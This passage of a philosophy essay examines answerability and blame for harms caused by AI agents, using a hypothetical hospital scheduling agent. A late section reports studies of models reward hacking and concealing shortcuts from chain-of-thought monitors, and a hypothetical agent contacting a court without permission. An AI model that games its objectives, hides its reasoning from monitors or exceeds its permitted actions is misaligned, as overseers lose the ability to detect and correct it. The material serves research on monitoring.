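Zimmerman's remaining objection is harder to meet. Owing someone an answer is a duty to do something from now on, whereas being blameworthy is a relation to what one has already done. A person can be answerable *to* someone for an act, but it makes no sense to call her "blameworthy to" someone. Zimmerman suggests that people owe answers partly because they are the sort of agents who can be blameworthy. If so, an account of answerability presupposes an account of blameworthiness and cannot replace it.

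If this is right, Smith has not found the core of moral responsibility, but people may still owe an answer after a harm, as they can owe an apology or repair. We could then ask when they owe an answer without first deciding whether they are to blame.

### Deserved harm

Rudy-Hiller argues in *It's (almost) all about desert* that philosophers of responsibility are mainly divided over whether responsibility is intrinsically connected to the harm or suffering that wrongdoers deserve, so the number of kinds may not be their most important disagreement. He calls those who think there is such a connection retributivists and those who deny it Strawsonians, though he does not count Strawson himself as a Strawsonian. Retributivists tend to think that the kind of responsibility that matters most is the one that could justify making someone suffer, and that it requires free will or control. Strawsonians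 study how people respond to one another, and they can more easily accept that different responses have different conditions. Rudy-Hiller places both Smith and Shoemaker among the Strawsonians.

He gives several reasons for thinking that resentment is not a sanction. A court can decide to fine someone, but nobody can decide to resent him. Sanctions also require authority, and moral equals have no authority to punish one another, though they may withdraw their trust or friendship. Shoemaker also argues from what angry people want. Suppose a man thinks the Holocaust was no big deal, and you insist he watch a powerful documentary about it. You know it will hurt him if it works, but you want him to recognise what happened, and the pain is a side effect. Shoemaker thinks angry blame seeks acknowledgement in the same way.

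Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke and Michael McKenna, reply that blame can make people suffer even when the blamer doesn't want them to, so desert is still relevant. This reply is plausible when blame is public. If newspapers name the manager who set the agent's target, she may lose friends and find it hard to get another job, even if each reader wants only that she face up to what she did. Whether it is fair to expose her to this is a separate question from whether any one patient's resentment is fitting.

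Rudy-Hiller proposes dividing the field into "retribution studies" and "interpersonal studies". He warns that this division differs from separating accountability from the other kinds of responsibility, because Strawsonians also have a notion of accountability, on which people are subject to one another's legitimate demands. So "nobody is accountable for the delay" could mean that nobody deserves to suffer for it or that the patient has no one to resent, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

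### Answers without sanctions

Suppose the hospital tells the patient that its managers are answerable for what they did but not open to blame. If Smith is right and the managers acted wrongly, this is inconsistent, because anyone who is answerable for a wrong is open to criticism for it. The managers can escape the criticism only by showing that they did nothing wrong, for instance because the bare target was a reasonable risk while patients were coming to harm on the waiting list.

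Her condition also limits what the managers have to answer for. The target and the power to cancel appointments reflect their judgment. If they never thought about follow-up appointments, that may reflect their judgment too. But no one at the hospital considered this patient's cancellation, and the late diagnosis does not obviously express anyone's view of what matters. Under Smith's account, then, the managers may be answerable for how they set up the agent, but no one may be answerable for the delay itself. Maximilian Kiener's theory of strict answerability drops her condition, so a person can owe an answer for a harm without being at fault.

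Smith's own account still allows a more modest distinction, between judging that a person is responsible and culpable and actively blaming or punishing her. If I spread malicious rumours about a friend, I am open to serious moral criticism, but it does not follow that anyone may formally punish me. Whether to voice a criticism or impose a penalty depends on further considerations, such as the critic's relationship to the wrongdoer, the importance of the fault and what the wrongdoer has done about it since. Legal punishment may have additional conditions. Watson's principle that people need a reasonable opportunity to avoid sanctions can be understood as a rule about how to treat people, without creating a second kind of responsibility.

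A person can demand a justification without blaming anyone, as Hubbs notes. Zimmerman discusses Scanlon's example of a close friend who joins in cruel jokes about you at a party. You may properly ask him to account for himself, even though blaming him would prove to be a mistake if he then gave a convincing justification.

The hospital could therefore require everyone involved to explain their decisions, and could promise that no one will lose their job over what they say. It can keep that promise, but it can't guarantee that the answers will give nobody grounds for blame, because someone may answer that patients who don't confirm their appointments aren't worth a phone call.

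Questioning can also become a penalty. Several days of hostile public questions might be worse for the clerk than a formal warning, whatever the hospital calls the process. To keep the request for reasons separate from a sanction, the hospital would have to limit who asks the questions, who hears the answers and what anyone may later do with them.

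## Being answerable without being at fault

Because Smith ties answerability to judgment, her account seems to leave nobody answerable for the patient's late diagnosis. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, keeps her definition of an answerable person as someone whom others can intelligibly ask for her reasons, but drops the tie to judgment. In his view, two things are together enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

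1. She caused the harm or contributed to it (the causation clause).
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type (the obligation clause).

Neither clause mentions fault. The obligation is only to take care, so someone can do everything it requires and still cause the harm through bad luck. Kiener calls being answerable without fault "strict moral answerability". The two clauses are together sufficient but not necessary, so a person who doesn't meet one of them could still be answerable on other grounds.

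### The faultless lorry driver

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams: a lorry driver hits and kills a child although he was driving carefully. Williams used it to illustrate what he called agent-regret. A bystander may be very sad about the child's death, but the driver also wishes that *he* had not caused it.

Kiener uses the case to ask what the driver owes the child's family. Like all drivers, he was obliged to guard against hitting pedestrians, and he hit one. He therefore meets both clauses and owes the parents an answer, even if he can say little more than that he took care and it was not enough. An eyewitness could tell them what happened, but only the driver can explain what he was doing and why he thought it was safe.

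The parents may ask the driver even if they already know he was careful. Kiener thinks he would still owe it to them to say so himself. The demand for an answer is therefore more than a way to find out whether someone was at fault.

Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, presents the case as a "Lorry Driver Paradox", three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true. Three such claims are that the driver is responsible for the child's death, that nobody is responsible for a harm without being at fault, and that the driver was not at fault. Many philosophers would reject the first. Strict answerability lets us keep it by rejecting the second.

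Kiener's article *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) also replies to the objection that strict answerability is a contradiction in terms. Smith ties answerability to judgment in her theory of when others can ask a person for their reasons, not in her definition of an answerable person, so Kiener can dispute the tie without contradicting himself.

### Gardner on unmet reasons

Kiener supports this verdict on the driver with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Gardner held that when someone fails to do what a reason favoured, the reason "does not evaporate" but becomes a reason for doing the next best thing. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and fails to, he has a reason to take them tomorrow. If he can't do that either, he should make it up to them in some other way, or at least apologise. This is true even if he was justified in not going. Kiener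 adds that someone who shrugged off the original reason would no longer be treating herself as a person to whom reasons apply.

Kiener argues that the next best thing for a driver who has killed a child through no fault of his own is to answer to the child's parents. If he tells them that it was bad luck and has nothing to do with him, he is being callous, and they can blame him for that even though they can't blame him for the accident. He also does them a further, "expressive" harm by failing to respond properly to the first one. Answering to them avoids this. The accident harmed them far more than him, and a right to demand an answer gives them some power over him in return.

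One step in this argument is weak, because Gardner was writing about people who did not do what they had reason to do, whereas the driver had an obligation to take care and met it. Kiener responds that the driver fell short in another sense, because his precautions did not achieve their aim. But people often miss their aims without leaving any reason unmet. The argument works better if the driver had two reasons, to take care and not to kill the child, since the second was unmet however carefully he drove. It seems plausible that he had both. But everyone has a reason not to kill anyone, whether or not they have a particular duty to guard against it, so it becomes harder to see why Kiener needs the obligation clause.

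Kiener offers his view as the best explanation of what we think the driver ought to do after the accident, and he does not claim to have proved it. We therefore have to compare it with other explanations.

### Duff and the comparison with strict liability

The word "strict" comes from criminal law, where it means that a court can convict someone without proof of intention, recklessness or negligence. Kiener credits the legal philosopher Antony Duff with the idea that moral answerability can also be strict. In *Answering for Crime*, Duff separates responsibility for an offence from liability to conviction. A woman may have to answer in court for killing an attacker, but she avoids conviction if her answer is that she acted in self-defence.

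Some laws require defendants to answer for their conduct before anyone has shown that they were at fault. In Britain, if prosecutors show that an employer exposed workers to a risk, the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable to protect them. Kiener's book draws on such reversed burdens of proof. He thinks philosophers can learn about moral responsibility by studying legal responsibility, and not just the other way round.

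Duff is also a source for the obligation clause. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies Duff's principle that what a person has to answer for afterwards depends on what she had to guard against beforehand.

Under strict liability, a court can punish a person or make her pay even if she shows that she took every precaution. If she is only strictly answerable, showing this may be her whole answer and can protect her from blame. If the hospital were strictly liable for the late diagnosis, it would have to compensate the patient however well it had tested the agent. If it were only strictly answerable, it would have to account for its testing to the patient, who might get nothing else.

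### Carol and Dan

When an autonomous lorry hits a pedestrian, nobody is in the lorry driver's position. Engineers wrote the software, testers tested it, designers chose the warnings, consultants estimated the risks and someone set the lorry going. Kiener simplifies this to two blameless people: Carol, an engineer who develops a self-driving car, and Dan, who uses it. He then varies how their actions lead to a crash.

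In one version, either person's action would have been enough to cause the crash. An unexpected anomaly in Carol's system makes the car accelerate, and so do Dan's settings, although he doesn't know they can have this effect. Kiener compares them to two assassins whose bullets hit the same victim at the same moment. If we asked only whether the victim would have survived without one assassin's shot, we would have to clear both assassins, which is absurd. So Kiener counts both Carol and Dan as causes, and both are answerable for the crash.

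In another version, Carol's safety system is only a backup cause. A glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. If it hadn't, a malfunction in the safety system Carol designed would have had the same result. But her system played no part in the crash, so she can truthfully deny having caused it, and only Dan has to answer for it. Someone could still ask her why the safety system was defective.

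Kiener thinks harms from AI mostly resemble a version of the case in which both contributions are needed to cause the harm. Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors detect a clear road, and it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan has bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids. The clinic case looks similar. A model's tendency to cancel unconfirmed appointments harms nobody until a hospital gives the model a waiting list to shorten and the power to cancel.

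### Why answerability is not a pie

The philosopher Sara Bernstein defends the principle that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her causal contribution. She reasons that we are responsible only for what we cause, and so only for the part of an outcome that we cause. On this principle, Carol and Dan might each be half responsible for the crash in the fog.

Kiener objects that causing part of an outcome is different from partly causing an outcome. Suppose that the assassins' two bullets are both needed to kill the victim. Each assassin partly caused the death, but neither caused a separate part of it. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility should not be cut up "like a pie" so that each person gets a smaller slice when more people are involved. Zimmerman was discussing blame, but the point also applies to answerability. If someone asks Carol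 why she released software that could misread fog, she does not answer the question by saying that Dan bought the tyres.

Kiener accepts proportionality in part, since he agrees that the amount someone contributed can affect *how* responsible she is. But as Bernstein points out, how to measure a contribution depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, an assassin contributes more when his bullet is enough on its own to kill. If it means making a difference, he contributes more when the victim would have lived without his shot.

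Whether someone is answerable does not depend on these measurements. The victims are either permitted to ask her for an answer or not, and Kiener thinks even a minute contribution is enough to permit it. A larger contribution may give her a stronger duty to reply, and may make it appropriate to approach her first.

This is an advantage over schemes that have to divide the cost of a harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a supply chain in which one company provides the training data, another trains the model, a third adapts it, a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. It is difficult to prove how much each contributed. The patient in the clinic case could ask for an answer without proving this, as long as she could show that the laboratory and the hospital had each contributed something. She would need some idea of the proportions to know whose duty to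 answer was strongest.

It is harder to say whether the clerk meets the causation clause, because his only contribution was failing to stop a cancellation. Kiener sets aside the problems that omissions raise for a causal condition, but most of what an overseer can do wrong is an omission. We could say that failing to prevent a harm counts as contributing to it when preventing it was the person's job. The clerk would then satisfy the causation clause, but only because of his obligation, so the two clauses would no longer be separate tests for overseers.

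### Too many people to ask

Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares an obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a medical system misdiagnosing a patient. Developers and users also have obligations that depend on their roles. Engineers should build in fail-safes, testers should try unusual scenarios, users should stay alert when they may have to take over, and executives should not let commercial goals override safety. When the system causes harm, many of these people will satisfy both clauses. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

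Kiener thinks an abundance of answerable people is a problem too. Nobody has the time or means to make them all answer, and picking out only a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He considers this dilemma an improvement on the responsibility gap because it is clearer what is wrong and what a solution would have to do.

The claim about injustice is doubtful, though. If Carol is fully answerable for the crash, asking her for an answer without asking Dan does not seem to wrong her. The choice need not be arbitrary either, since Kiener himself says it may be right to start with whoever is more responsible. In the clinic case, the patient has another reason to start with the hospital, because she put herself in its care. Selective questioning is unfair mainly when the questioning is itself a burden, for example if reporters hound the clerk for a week and never call the laboratory.

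Baum and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about having an abundance of answerable parties. They argue that the person who sets an agent to work and the company that provides it can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The only remaining question is in what order to ask them, which they consider tractable because the responsibility already exists. But their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and they say it needs further work before it can cover several people who share the oversight or an institution that acts as the supervisor. The hospital is an institution whose managers and clerk share the oversight, so the account does not yet settle who should answer first in the clinic.

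### Taking responsibility

The dilemma could be easier if one of the answerable people volunteers, because others can then hold her answerable without singling her out unjustly. Philosophers had already discussed volunteers, but as a way to fill a gap in responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's reasons for not blaming an autonomous weapon or its programmers, and agree with him that someone must be responsible. They propose that a president or a senior officer could sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons do. She would then be responsible even for a massacre she did not cause. People can create this link by agreement, as they do between a word and an object. Similarly, a ship's captain accepts blame for the crew's conduct as part of the job. Champagne and Tonkens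 think informed consent makes this arrangement fair, though without consent it would be scapegoating. If nobody is willing to sign, they think the military should not use the weapons.

This would give commanders a good reason to be careful. But in 2022 Kiener, who defended his own version of taking responsibility that year, objected that a signature cannot make blame appropriate. An officer who deployed the weapons carelessly is to blame whether or not she signed. If she did nothing wrong, signing doesn't change that, any more than a man becomes worthy of hatred by declaring that he is. She could still agree to resign or go to prison if something went wrong, but that would show only that she had accepted the penalty, not that she deserved it.

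In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, David Enoch (2011) offers a different account of what a volunteer does. He points out that none of us can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's slave-owning by announcing that we are, because it is too far from anything we did, whereas we are responsible for our own actions without announcing anything. What he calls penumbral agency lies between these extremes, and may include the actions of one's country, the actions of one's young children and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. Enoch thinks we are not responsible for these things, but that we can become responsible by taking responsibility and sometimes have a moral duty to do so. One of his examples is the lorry driver, who is not responsible for the child's death when it happens but may have a duty to make himself responsible for it.

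Kiener's 2022 proposal was narrower than either of these. He argued that people can make themselves answerable by declaration, before or after the harm, but cannot make themselves open to blame. Only those involved in developing or using the AI system can make such a declaration, and it is worth more from someone who was close to the harm or played an important part in it. He compared the declaration to a promise. When you promise to help a friend move house, she gains not only your help but also a claim to it that only she can waive. The victim of an accident likewise has an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in receiving one out of kindness.

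Like a promise, a declaration can create duties for the future but can't change the past. The hospital's director could commit herself to explaining the late diagnosis, but that commitment couldn't make the delay an expression of her character or a result of her disregard for the patient.

Some critics doubt that a declaration can create responsibility out of nothing. In 2024 Kiener offered them a way to accept volunteers: if the volunteer was strictly answerable all along, her declaration creates no new responsibility and only permits others to direct their demands to her. His book compares this to a state waiving its immunity in international law. The state allows a court to hear a claim against it but does not concede that the claim is right.

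Such permission deals with the volunteer's own complaint about being singled out. It doesn't release the other people, who are each fully answerable too, and the patient may reasonably want to hear from the laboratory even after the hospital's director has come forward. A volunteer may also know too little to be much use. And a hospital might pressure the clerk to volunteer so that his managers don't have to. Champagne and Tonkens say that if someone is forced to accept responsibility, the responsibility falls on whoever forced them, but an employee can feel a lot of pressure before it amounts to force.

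Perhaps nobody will volunteer. Kiener earlier suggested that certain jobs should require people to take responsibility. This requirement is easier to defend if they agree only to answer than if they agree to accept blame for things that are not their fault. But a patient would then be relying on a term of employment rather than on someone choosing to step forward after the patient was harmed.

### Is the driver really responsible?

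Shoemaker says explicitly that the lorry driver is not answerable for the accident. In his theory, a harm reflects someone's judgment if she still endorses her reason for acting, or if it makes sense for her to revisit how she made the decision and change something. The driver does not think he had a good reason to hit a child, and he has nothing to change, because he drove well. Shoemaker also holds that people are answerable only if they had the ability and the opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had no such opportunity, because he had no warning that the child was about to run into the road.

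Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity, and Baum and colleagues adopt this reply. The driver had no chance to respond at the moment of the accident, but he had earlier chances to take precautions, such as checking his brakes or slowing down near a school. The reasons for taking those precautions were the same as the reasons not to hit a child. So he had an opportunity to respond to those reasons, and he did so by taking the precautions.

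The reply shows that it makes sense to ask the driver how he drove, but it does not clearly show that he is answerable for the child's *death*. Another driver could take exactly the same precautions on the same road and never meet a child. The two would have had the same opportunities, so their opportunities can't explain why only one of them has a death to answer for. Smith or Shoemaker could say that both are answerable for the same thing, their driving, and that the death gives the parents a special right to question one of them.

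The parents would probably ask the same questions on either view, but the difference affects what a hospital can truthfully say about a late diagnosis. On Kiener's view, the managers are answerable for the delay. On the rival view, they are answerable only for how they set up and supervised the agent, although the delay entitles the patient to ask.

A sceptic might also say that the driver has only a duty of decency. After an accident, a passer-by should call an ambulance and comfort the family, and nobody thinks this makes her responsible for what happened. Kiener can reply that the parents have a right to demand an explanation from the driver but not from the passer-by. Baum and colleagues describe this right as a power, in the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's sense, because the parents' asking obliges the driver to respond.

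This is a real difference, but people can have that power over someone who is not responsible for the harm. Suppose a new director joins the hospital a month after the late diagnosis. The patient may have a right to an explanation from her because she now speaks for the hospital. If the driver is responsible and the director is not, it must be because he caused the harm, and the dispute is about whether causing harm without fault is enough to make someone responsible.

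Enoch's theory explains most of the same reactions without claiming that the driver is already answerable. Enoch can agree that the driver would be callous to walk away, because the driver has a duty to take responsibility. The parents seem to have a claim on the driver before he has said anything or taken responsibility, which favours Kiener. Enoch could answer that their claim is for him to take responsibility. I doubt that reactions to the case can decide between the two theories, so Enoch's alternative weakens Kiener's appeal to the best explanation.

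Whether strict answerability counts as responsibility matters less to the patient than to philosophers, because she can use a right to an answer either way. It matters more to someone who cites strict answerability as proof that there is no responsibility gap. Kiener can still argue that proper answers would remove the need for blame, whatever we call them.

### Harms nobody had to guard against

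*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of responsibility: authorship of an action and liability for it, a duty of care for certain tasks, and an obligation to justify what one does. Buddeberg observes that the debate about AI concentrates on authorship and liability, and to some extent on justification. Kiener's condition makes the obligation to justify depend on the duty of care, because it applies only to people who already had to guard against that type of harm. We know roughly which harms a driver has to guard against, but such a list is much harder to draw up for a general-purpose agent that can write to anyone and use any website.

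Baum and colleagues allow for this difficulty by letting a person reply that a harm falls outside what her role required her to guard against. Their promise that someone will be answerable covers only harms within that role. The following case, which is not theirs, shows how much this exception could matter.

Suppose the hospital's agent is trying to free up a surgeon's Thursday. It finds that she is due to testify in court that day, so it writes to the court and truthfully explains how long her waiting list is. The court postpones the trial, and the defendant, whom a jury later acquits, spends another month in jail. The hospital contributed to that extra month, but its managers' obligations concerned delayed treatment, lost records and breaches of confidentiality. Neither they nor the laboratory had a duty to guard against prolonging a stranger's detention.

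One could describe the harm more broadly, as the result of an agent contacting outsiders without permission, and the hospital plausibly did have to guard against that. But any harm fits a broad enough description. If the relevant type is "harm to someone", the obligation clause excludes nobody, and Kiener insists that the obligations concern specific types of harm.

A sensible compromise is to describe the harm in terms general enough that someone could have taken precautions against it. Hospitals don't have policies on postponed trials, but they can restrict whom their agents write to. By this test, the managers are answerable for the defendant's extra month in jail. If they gave the agent an unrestricted email account without considering the risks, they are probably also at fault, and we can question them on that basis without a theory of strict answerability.

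This still leaves cases in which the managers set reasonable limits and the agent did a kind of harm that those limits weren't meant to prevent. Such cases should become rarer, because after one agent has delayed a trial, other hospitals know to guard against it, but this doesn't help the defendant whose trial was delayed first.

His case also creates a problem for Kiener's argument about the lorry driver. If the hospital told the defendant that it had nothing to do with his month in jail, this would seem callous in much the same way as the driver walking away from the parents. But the hospital, unlike the driver, may have had no obligation to guard against what happened. If callousness is a sign of answerability, the hospital is answerable even if it does not meet the obligation clause. Kiener can accept this, because his condition is only sufficient, but he would then need another condition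 to cover the case. Causation alone would not work, because the patients who made the waiting list so long would then have to answer to the defendant too. If the hospital's callousness instead shows only a lack of decency, the same may be true of the driver's.

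## What counts as an answer when no one fully understands the system

Suppose the patient has a right to an answer, either because the hospital's managers are strictly answerable or because they were at fault. She asks why the agent cancelled her appointment, and the laboratory replies that nobody knows exactly. The model has billions of numerical weights, and no engineer can trace how they led to this cancellation. Whether the hospital has failed to answer her depends on what she was asking for.

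### Three things the patient may want

She may want to know what caused the agent to cancel her appointment instead of flagging it for the clerk. She may want the humans' reasons, such as why the laboratory released the model and why the managers relied on it. Or she may want the hospital to acknowledge that it contributed to the delay and that what happened to her matters.

A causal explanation does not justify anything by itself. Even if engineers could one day trace the cancellation through every weight in the network, the patient could still ask why anyone had given the network the power to cancel.

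The managers can also give their reasons for using the agent when nobody can explain its output. Suppose they ran it on old records for three months while a doctor checked each cancellation it proposed, that it made fewer mistakes than the clerks had, and that patients were coming to harm on the waiting list. These reasons are an answer, and perhaps a good one. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century with little idea of how they worked, and could justify this by their patients' outcomes.

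In other circumstances the same ignorance makes for a bad answer. Suppose the managers say they trusted the agent because it cancelled only duplicate bookings. That is a claim about how the agent selects appointments, and nobody had checked it. Or suppose the agent cancelled several appointments during the trial, nobody could work out why, and the managers went ahead anyway. If they now say "We didn't know why it did that", they are giving a reason they should have stopped.

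The managers' ignorance matters only if their case for relying on the agent depended on what they didn't know. Good trial results can support relying on the agent even if no one understands how it works, but only for patients like those in the trial. If the trial left out cancer follow-ups, its results gave the managers little reason to trust the agent with them.

An acknowledgement requires less knowledge. Kiener says that answering may sometimes only require acknowledging responsibility or apologising. Even the lorry driver's short statement that he did his best assures the parents that he meant no harm and shares their values. The hospital can't honestly say the same until it has investigated. It can't even acknowledge its part in the delay until it knows that its agent, not the patient, cancelled the appointment.

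Kiener concludes that answerability "is not identical to explainability". An answer consists of a person's reasons, so it doesn't have to include a sophisticated account of what happened. If he is right, the model's opacity doesn't excuse the managers from answering.

### Explanations owed to the people affected

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) starts from Aristotle's view that a responsible person must not be ignorant of what she is doing. Aristotle counts ignorance of the instrument she is using as one form of this ignorance. A judge who relies on a program's estimate that a prisoner will reoffend, without knowing how the program reached it, is ignorant in this way.

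One argument for explainable AI starts from the needs of the person who acts. Coeckelbergh adds another from the needs of the person acted upon, whom he calls the "responsibility patient". For example, a prisoner can rightly ask the judge to explain her decision, and if he is unable to ask, someone else can ask for him. Coeckelbergh thinks this may be the more important justification. The purpose of making a program's workings visible is to enable a human being to answer the people her decision affects.

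Coeckelbergh therefore requires only that the system be transparent enough for one person to explain a decision to another. Research on explanation suggests that people select what they think the listener needs, and neither give nor expect a full chain of causes. He recommends asking the people affected what they want to know. The patient in the clinic case may not care about the model's weights but care a great deal about whether the agent had access to her biopsy result.

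Coeckelbergh is closer to Kiener than this emphasis on explanation suggests. He asks whether people need explanations or reasons, leaves the question partly open, and holds that only humans can really give either. But he also says that someone who follows an AI's recommendation and can't explain her decision has failed the person the decision affects. That is right if she can give no reasons for her decision, but less clearly right if she just can't say why the program made the recommendation, since she may have had good grounds for relying on it.

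Those grounds may still not be the ones the affected person is owed. "The program is usually right" supports a policy of using the program, but it is not a reason specific to this prisoner. Many people would think a prisoner facing a longer sentence is entitled to reasons that concern him. The patient has a similar but weaker claim. The managers may be able to justify using the agent for thousands of appointments without being able to explain why she should have lost hers. Kiener's distinction shows that they can still answer her, though their answer may not be enough.

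Coeckelbergh thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation where decisions are made so fast that "the 'Why?' always comes too late", as in high-frequency trading.

### Herbert and the unexplained recommendation

Computer scientists make systems explainable mainly by building models that people can easily understand or by adding explanations after a decision (*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, 2022). They hope that either approach will make it easier to hold the right humans responsible. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask what kind of explanation would do this.

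Their example is Herbert, a manager who makes the final hiring decisions with the help of a program. The program ranks April, a Black applicant, too low because it is biased against Black women. An independent body has accredited the program, so Herbert justifiably believes it is fair, and he rejects her. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. He therefore meets the epistemic condition for the rejection but not for the discrimination.

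In a second version, Herbert has already put April among his top three when he sees that the program has left her out. The program may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so either decision will be arbitrary. Baum, Mantel and colleagues conclude that Herbert doesn't need an unexplained recommendation when it matches his own judgment, and can't use it responsibly when it conflicts with his judgment and his own reasons are inconclusive.

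They propose that the program give "reason explanations", which would list the main pieces of information that counted for and against April, how much each counted, and whether any cancelled another. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program might treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree, as a mark against April's integrity, or as both. If Herbert learns only that the program would have recommended her without the bribe, he can't tell which. With a reason explanation, he could see which, check the facts, disagree about their weight and reach his own decision. "Reason" here means only information that helped determine the output, and doesn't imply that the program was aware of anything.

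The dilemma is overstated. Agreement between two fairly independent assessments should make Herbert more confident, and he can also consult the program's track record. Baum, Mantel and colleagues accept that a track record sometimes helps, but reply that Herbert's own may be just as good, and that it is hard to tell how often anyone has picked the best applicant.

Their argument is also mainly about blame. In a footnote they say that reason explanations would put Herbert in a position to be answerable too, because he could cite the reasons he took to justify his decision. But he can cite *a* reason without such explanations. If April asks why he followed advice he couldn't check, he can say that the program was accredited. With an explanation, he could give a better answer, including reasons about April herself, but on Kiener's view he owes her an answer either way.

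Nobody in the clinic is in Herbert's position, because the agent cancels appointments without asking. A later paper by Baum, Kiener and two others deals with agents of this kind and moves much of the reason-giving to before the agent starts. It proposes that the person in charge first write a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's rules and constraints, the values it should respect, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to a human. After the agent has acted, she inspects the logs and the justifications the system produced, and revises the agenda.

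They compare this with managing people. A manager can leave much unsaid because an employee has professional training and she can ask him whether he sees why something matters. She can't depend on either with an AI agent, so she has to state her broader aims. Doing so would also help her answer for the agent's actions later. If the managers wrote in January that the agent must never cancel a follow-up after a biopsy, the patient has evidence of what they were thinking then, which they could not have made up after her diagnosis. The agent's own justifications are a different kind of evidence, useful only if they are connected to what actually led it to act.

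### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. The scheduling agent might have written that the patient had not confirmed and that cancelling would shorten the list. This looks like the explanation that Baum, Mantel and colleagues wanted, in plain English and without extra work.

A model's reasoning can be good evidence about its behavior. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, published in 2025, used programming tasks to test whether one model could catch another in "reward hacking", which means earning a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. A monitor that read the other model's reasoning could do far better than one that saw only its actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

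Training can weaken the connection between a model's written reasoning and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run that put direct pressure on the written reasoning and was not part of any production model. During the run, features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in its reasoning. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

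During training, the share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, so that training no longer put direct pressure on it, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. Even at the end of the first run, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An investigator learns much more from finding a damaging admission in such a text than from finding only innocent remarks.

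Models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected.

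*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), summarises two of the tests. In one, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six. In the other, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

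Deciding to cancel an unconfirmed appointment is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a current model could make that decision while writing down only some of the considerations behind it, or none. The hospital's agent may not have done this, but the hospital still can't treat the agent's text as a full account of why it cancelled the appointment, and should not present it to the patient as one.

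The agent's actions may not show why it acted as it did. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The clinic case may be like this, because a cancellation looks the same in the booking system whether the agent overlooked the biopsy or considered it and gave it no weight.

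Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes detectors that pick it up as the model runs. These detectors don't depend on what the model writes. They could help show that the agent was exploiting its target at the expense of the task, but they would not by themselves show why it chose this patient's appointment.

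Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that we should not give up the ability to scrutinise AI to make it more capable. For the patient, losing that ability mostly weakens the causal explanation. The humans can still give their reasons, and they now have one more decision to justify. If the managers could have chosen an agent whose conduct was easier to check, she can ask why they didn't.

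### What an audit record adds

Coeckelbergh observed that without a record of who did what and when, it may be impossible to work out who was responsible. Most computer logs are poorly suited to this because engineers keep them to find faults. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, point out that nobody can prove from such logs who made each entry, whether the entries are in the right order, or whether someone has deleted any. Every party has a motive to dispute the logs once money or blame is at stake.

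Du and Chen propose an audit system for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Each participant signs every message with a private digital key. The message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it is meant to have. The system then adds the message to a record whose existing entries nobody can alter without detection.

After a harm, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of remaining messages that would have had to be different for the harm not to occur, and re-runs the episode with those changes to check. Each set receives a grade:

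ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of messages in the set, and |W| is the number of other messages that the test must keep as they actually were. A participant's grade is the highest grade any of their messages receives.

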